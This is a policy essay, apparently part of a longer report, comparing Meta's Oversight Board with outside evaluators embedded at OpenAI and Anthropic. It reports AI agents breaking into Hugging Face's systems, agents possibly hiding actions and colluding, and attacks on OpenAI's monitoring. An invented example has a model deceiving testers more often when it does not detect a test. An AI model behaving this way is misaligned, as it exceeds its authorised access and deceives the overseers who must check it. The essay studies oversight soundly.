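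### Objections to the Board as a model

Yoshino discussed the Board as a model for AI on a Lawfare podcast with Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who has studied the Board since its creation. He compared his work to judicial review, with Meta's content rules in place of statutes. The comparison describes the Board's reasoning about a post well, but it fits the Board's position much less well, because Meta both writes the rules and is the party under review. Meta rewrote several of those rules in January 2025 without consulting the Board, and the Board, unlike a court, has to ask the party it reviews for its budget.

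*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* makes this objection in legal terms, describing the Board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator", whose decisions "technically bind no one". Campaigners had reached a harsher conclusion by early 2025. The Citizens' *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes Ben Wyskida of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, an independent group of critics, who called on the Members to resign and said "the experiment has failed".

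Wyskida's verdict is too sweeping. The Board has restored posts, changed rules and published information that Meta would probably have kept private, and it has criticised Meta while its own funding was in doubt. But a body can do useful work for several years and still be a bad model if the company it oversees can shrink it at any time. Platformer's report that Meta might stop paying after 2028 supports the critics here. The Board's search for clients perhaps supports them more strongly, because the Board needs Meta's permission to work for anyone else, which is the obvious way to become less dependent on Meta.

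Having several clients would make the overseer less dependent on any one of them. If six companies each paid a sixth of the cost, an angry client could take away about 17% of the budget instead of nearly all of it. But the overseer would have to attract and keep customers, and companies could shop around for the most lenient overseer. Credit rating agencies had many clients before the 2008 financial crisis and still gave high ratings to bad securities whose issuers were paying them. A compulsory levy on all large AI developers would avoid this, because no company could leave, but it would require legislation, which Yoshino and Lemos consider too slow to rely on alone.

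The Members who recommend the Board's model stand to gain from it. The company that pays them depends on Meta and wants new clients, and AI developers have far more money than it needs. Yoshino and Lemos disclosed that they are Members and acknowledged that the Board is "far from perfect", but did not mention that the Board had been talking to AI companies about working for them. The July study disclosed Meta's funding in a research note, which did not mention those talks either.

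This interest does not make their arguments wrong, and the Board has not obviously flattered possible clients. Claude Sonnet 4, whose developer Yoshino and Lemos singled out for praise, had the widest gap of the eight models in the table. But a body seeking clients also benefits from finding problems it could be hired to fix. The next study would be easier to trust if the Board published the full set of responses and named the AI companies it was talking to.

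## Outside investigators at frontier AI labs, 2026: staff and access compared

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.) OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examine how the agents had behaved. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and records.

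These researchers are much better equipped than the Board's staff to investigate an AI model. But they had no standing right to investigate OpenAI, which set many of the terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the conditions the investigators worked under as well as their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood and was on contract to METR, so the two organisations carried out a joint inquiry and published one report.

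They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) announced the same day that their assessment would inform its own technical report. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The three of them spent at most 18 working days there between them. They published their report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

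OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries a day earlier. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

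The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR wants a full inquiry to cover the causes and the fixes, and acknowledges that it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Within this scope, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning through a task. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had locked it away and said its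 own researchers could not use it either.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI added a much larger set, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether anything important was missing, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The Board had no comparable way to test Meta's early account of cross-check, which left out the programme's scale.

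OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the time of each action with the time and computing power available, so they devised a way to estimate the times and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. When Meta told the Board that it could not count the posts it had wrongly removed in the Öcalan case, the Board had nobody with enough access to the data to try counting them.

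OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it gave the researchers free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They needed the models because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word). Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. So the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

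### Who could stop publication

The agreement guaranteed that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. This power was very broad, because almost all the researchers' evidence came from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI appears to have redacted fairly sparingly. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. One noted redaction concerned how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the raw chains of thought, citing intellectual property. The researchers' private report to the company had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others.

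METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The criticism is fair about OpenAI's control over publication and the choice of questions, but less fair about records, because OpenAI provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice agreed to extend the work.

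### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for slower progress in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the promise the same day. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

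Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that in negotiations as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

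Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, but without revealing the redacted material.

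Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. This could matter more than access to any particular database, because an evaluator who talks to staff every day may hear about a failed test before knowing enough to request its results. The team must not share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

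The labs have some reason to fear leaks. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

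Accenture is the most doubtful choice. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems a sensible minimum, because a critical report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation contract.

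METR has avoided that conflict by refusing payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and free use of them (METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as providers). It also raised about $71 million in funding commitments from elsewhere in the six months to August 2026. Unlike the Board, METR could survive financially if it lost any one company's goodwill, but it could no longer examine that company's unreleased models.

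### OpenAI's four pilot projects

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. The four have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
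- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.

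Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

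Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from false rumors, but it works badly when a warning exists only in an employee's memory, because the public would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something but not what the employee had said.

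In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the projects but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

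On these terms, thezvi is right, but the pilots may still lead to more. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would examine how test results affect decisions to release models.

A dispute over dismissed staff may make the interviews harder. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to tell an evaluator much.

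### How the arrangements compare

The table compares the Board with the July inquiry and the two embedded teams whose terms are clearest.

| | Oversight Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Meta, through the Trust | No fee; about $400,000 in model use from OpenAI | METR takes no payment for evaluations | Fee, if any, unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power |
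| Staff | 70 when last reported | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Technical skill | Policy, human rights and public data; outside experts for other subjects | Testing models and analysing transcripts | Testing models and assessing risks | Testing models for covert misbehaviour |
| Choice of subject | The Board chooses from appeals and Meta's referrals | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | Questions agreed with OpenAI |
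| Access to raw records | What Meta supplies | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Internal systems, with three main exclusions | Agreed models, periods and data |
| Right to publish | Yes, apart from Meta's confidential information | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | Yes, after narrow redactions | Yes, but OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
| Are refusals public? | In detail for 2021, less regularly since | The researchers noted important redactions | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can report refusals to confirm staff accounts |

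The Board has by far the largest staff, but few of them could do METR's work. The Board's July study of ten AI models used the same interfaces as any customer, while METR has tested models that are not available to customers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Meta was one of the four, although it had refused to give its own Board the names on the cross-check list.

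The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because sharing an internal model's reasoning raises fewer privacy problems than sharing a list of users. But it suggests that companies will share very sensitive material when they trust the recipient's skill and discretion, at least for a short project with agreed limits.

The Board's main advantage is that it chooses its own cases. It can take an appeal that is embarrassing for Meta without Meta's agreement, and Meta then has to respond. METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access, and other labs could have kept similar incidents secret.

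### Four requests to an imaginary lab

In this invented example, a lab wants to release a new model and tells its overseer that the model tried to deceive testers in 28 of 1,000 test runs. The overseer asks for the raw transcripts, how often the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, a list of tests the lab did not run, and the names of the people who approved the release.

Suppose the lab has copied Meta's grounds for refusal, which cover need, feasibility, legal privilege, and legal, privacy or safety concerns.

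| Request | Most likely ground for refusal | What a fair reading of that ground would block |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Safety or privacy concerns | Dangerous instructions and customers' data |
| Behaviour when the model recognises a test | Not technically feasible | The whole answer, if the lab has never measured it |
| Tests not run | Not reasonably required | An unlimited list, but not tests the lab planned and dropped |
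| Who approved the release | Not reasonably required | Nothing, if the overseer is reviewing the decision |

The lab would have a good reason to withhold some of the transcripts, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce text that nobody should circulate. But it could remove those passages or let the overseer read them on a secure computer in the lab's offices. OpenAI's handover of about 1,300 transcripts suggests that sharing them is technically feasible.

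The lab might be worried mainly about trade secrets, which Meta's grounds do not mention. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from the raw chains of thought, because a competitor could learn from them how OpenAI trains its models. A lab that copied Meta's clause would probably add trade secrets as a ground. An overseer should then insist that this ground apply only to publication, since the overseer can read a trade secret without publishing it.

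The second request matters because the average may be misleading. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 800 of 1,000 runs, and the model tried to deceive the testers in eight of those (1%). In the other 200 runs, it tried 20 times (10%). If real users' tasks rarely look like tests, the 10% rate is a better guide to ordinary use than the 2.8% average the lab reported.

If the lab had never sorted its runs this way, it could truthfully reply that it had no such figure, as Meta often did about error rates. An overseer with the transcripts could sort the runs itself. Even then, the model might recognise a test without writing that it had, or the suspicious-looking tests might offer less reason to deceive. A better experiment would give the model the same tasks with and without clues that they are tests. That requires access to the model and enough computing power to run it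 many times. The METR team at Anthropic could plausibly do this, but the Board could not with its present rights and staff.

The third request is too broad, because the number of tests a lab has not run is unlimited. The overseer should ask for tests that the lab's safety policy required, that its staff proposed, or that it started and abandoned. The lab would have records of many of these. It could hardly call those records unnecessary, because they would show whether it had dropped a test that was likely to give bad results.

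Nobody can answer the fourth question by testing the model. The lab could protect junior employees by giving job titles instead of names. Lawyer–client privilege would cover the legal advice behind the decision, but not who made it. The lab could still refuse to answer if it decided that the overseer needed to judge only the model. Meta refused to tell the Board whether its policy team in South Africa included South Africans, an even simpler question.

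Under a fair reading of Meta's grounds for refusing requests, the overseer would therefore get most of what it wanted, except figures that do not exist. But a lab that can judge its own refusals, as Meta can, could block all four requests without breaking its rules.

### Why a case file is not enough

The strongest argument against copying the Board is that its procedure suits disputes about things that have already happened. A Facebook post stays the same while a panel judges it, but a model may behave well in 1,000 conversations and badly in the next, or behave differently once it can use other software. An overseer has to design experiments to find out how a model will behave, and experts cannot yet do this reliably. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply outside the settings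 tested.

Experiments also cost more than legal research. METR and Redwood used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models for each day on site. At that rate, an overseer working 250 days a year would need nearly $17 million for model use alone, more than Meta's reported contribution of $13 million to the Board in May 2026. Most days would be cheaper, because few investigations involve so many transcripts. But a body with the Board's budget would probably have to ask the lab for free computing power, as METR did, and the lab could then limit the investigation by providing less of it.

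The Board would also be too slow, since it aims to decide a case in 90 days and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. METR and Redwood also arrived too late to stop the attack, because they reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the period they investigated had ended. To prevent such an incident, somebody has to monitor the agents while they work, which neither a panel nor a visiting investigator can do. Outside investigators can test the monitoring, however, which is much closer to prevention than any ruling. In October 2026 METR reported that an employee, with a colleague from Redwood, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new weaknesses.

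### What a right to ask would add

These objections count against having a panel judge models from a file, but much less against giving an outside body a standing right to question a lab. Asking who approved a release or which tests the lab dropped requires no experiment. The Board's staff handled 313 questions in 2021 alongside their other work. A few people who understood AI development could question several labs.

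These questions are more useful because test results are not a reliable guide to how models behave in the real world. An overseer therefore has more reason to ask whether the lab's staff raised doubts, what its managers did about them and how much uncertainty they accepted. Evaluators can find this out only if their agreement covers the company's decisions as well as its models. Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to cover decisions, but OpenAI's first pilots largely do not.

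A standing right would also help with the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described. An overseer entitled to ask about every serious incident would not have to worry that a harsh report would keep it from being invited back. The right would need to rest on a law or a contract that the lab could not end at will. Otherwise, the lab would still decide whether the overseer could return.

Publishing refusals would add little to the cost. Evaluators already report some of what they could not see, but each under a separate agreement. If every lab's overseer listed its unanswered questions and the reasons given, as the Board did for 2021, readers could see which labs had disclosed their dropped tests.

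Labs could reasonably object that publishing a question may be dangerous. If an overseer asked whether a lab had fixed a particular weakness and the lab refused to answer, attackers would know where to look. The overseer could delay publication until the lab had dealt with the problem. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded evaluators already provide for "responsible disclosure periods", so a delay should not be hard for a lab to accept.

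The objection that refusals may have no consequences is harder to answer. Meta is not known to have answered any of the seven questions it declined in the Trump case, despite the publicity. A lab racing its competitors might accept a day of bad headlines to keep a damaging test result private. Publishing a refusal works best when somebody else can act on it, such as a customer deciding whether to buy the model or a legislator who can demand the answer.

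An overseer with a right to ask questions can also get answers that are true but leave out the main point, as Meta's first answer about cross-check did. Embedded evaluators could help because they may come across a problem that nobody outside the company knows to ask about. The two arrangements would work well together. The evaluators would run experiments and talk to staff, while a separate body would use the right to information that Yoshino and Lemos left off their list to pursue what the evaluators' agreements excluded.

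Neither arrangement settles who decides when a lab and its overseer disagree about a refusal. OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes, and METR can complain publicly about Anthropic's redactions, but that does not oblige Anthropic to disclose anything. A court can order disclosure. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents, and a judge can rule on OpenAI's claims of privilege. That could take years, and the court might seal the most revealing documents.
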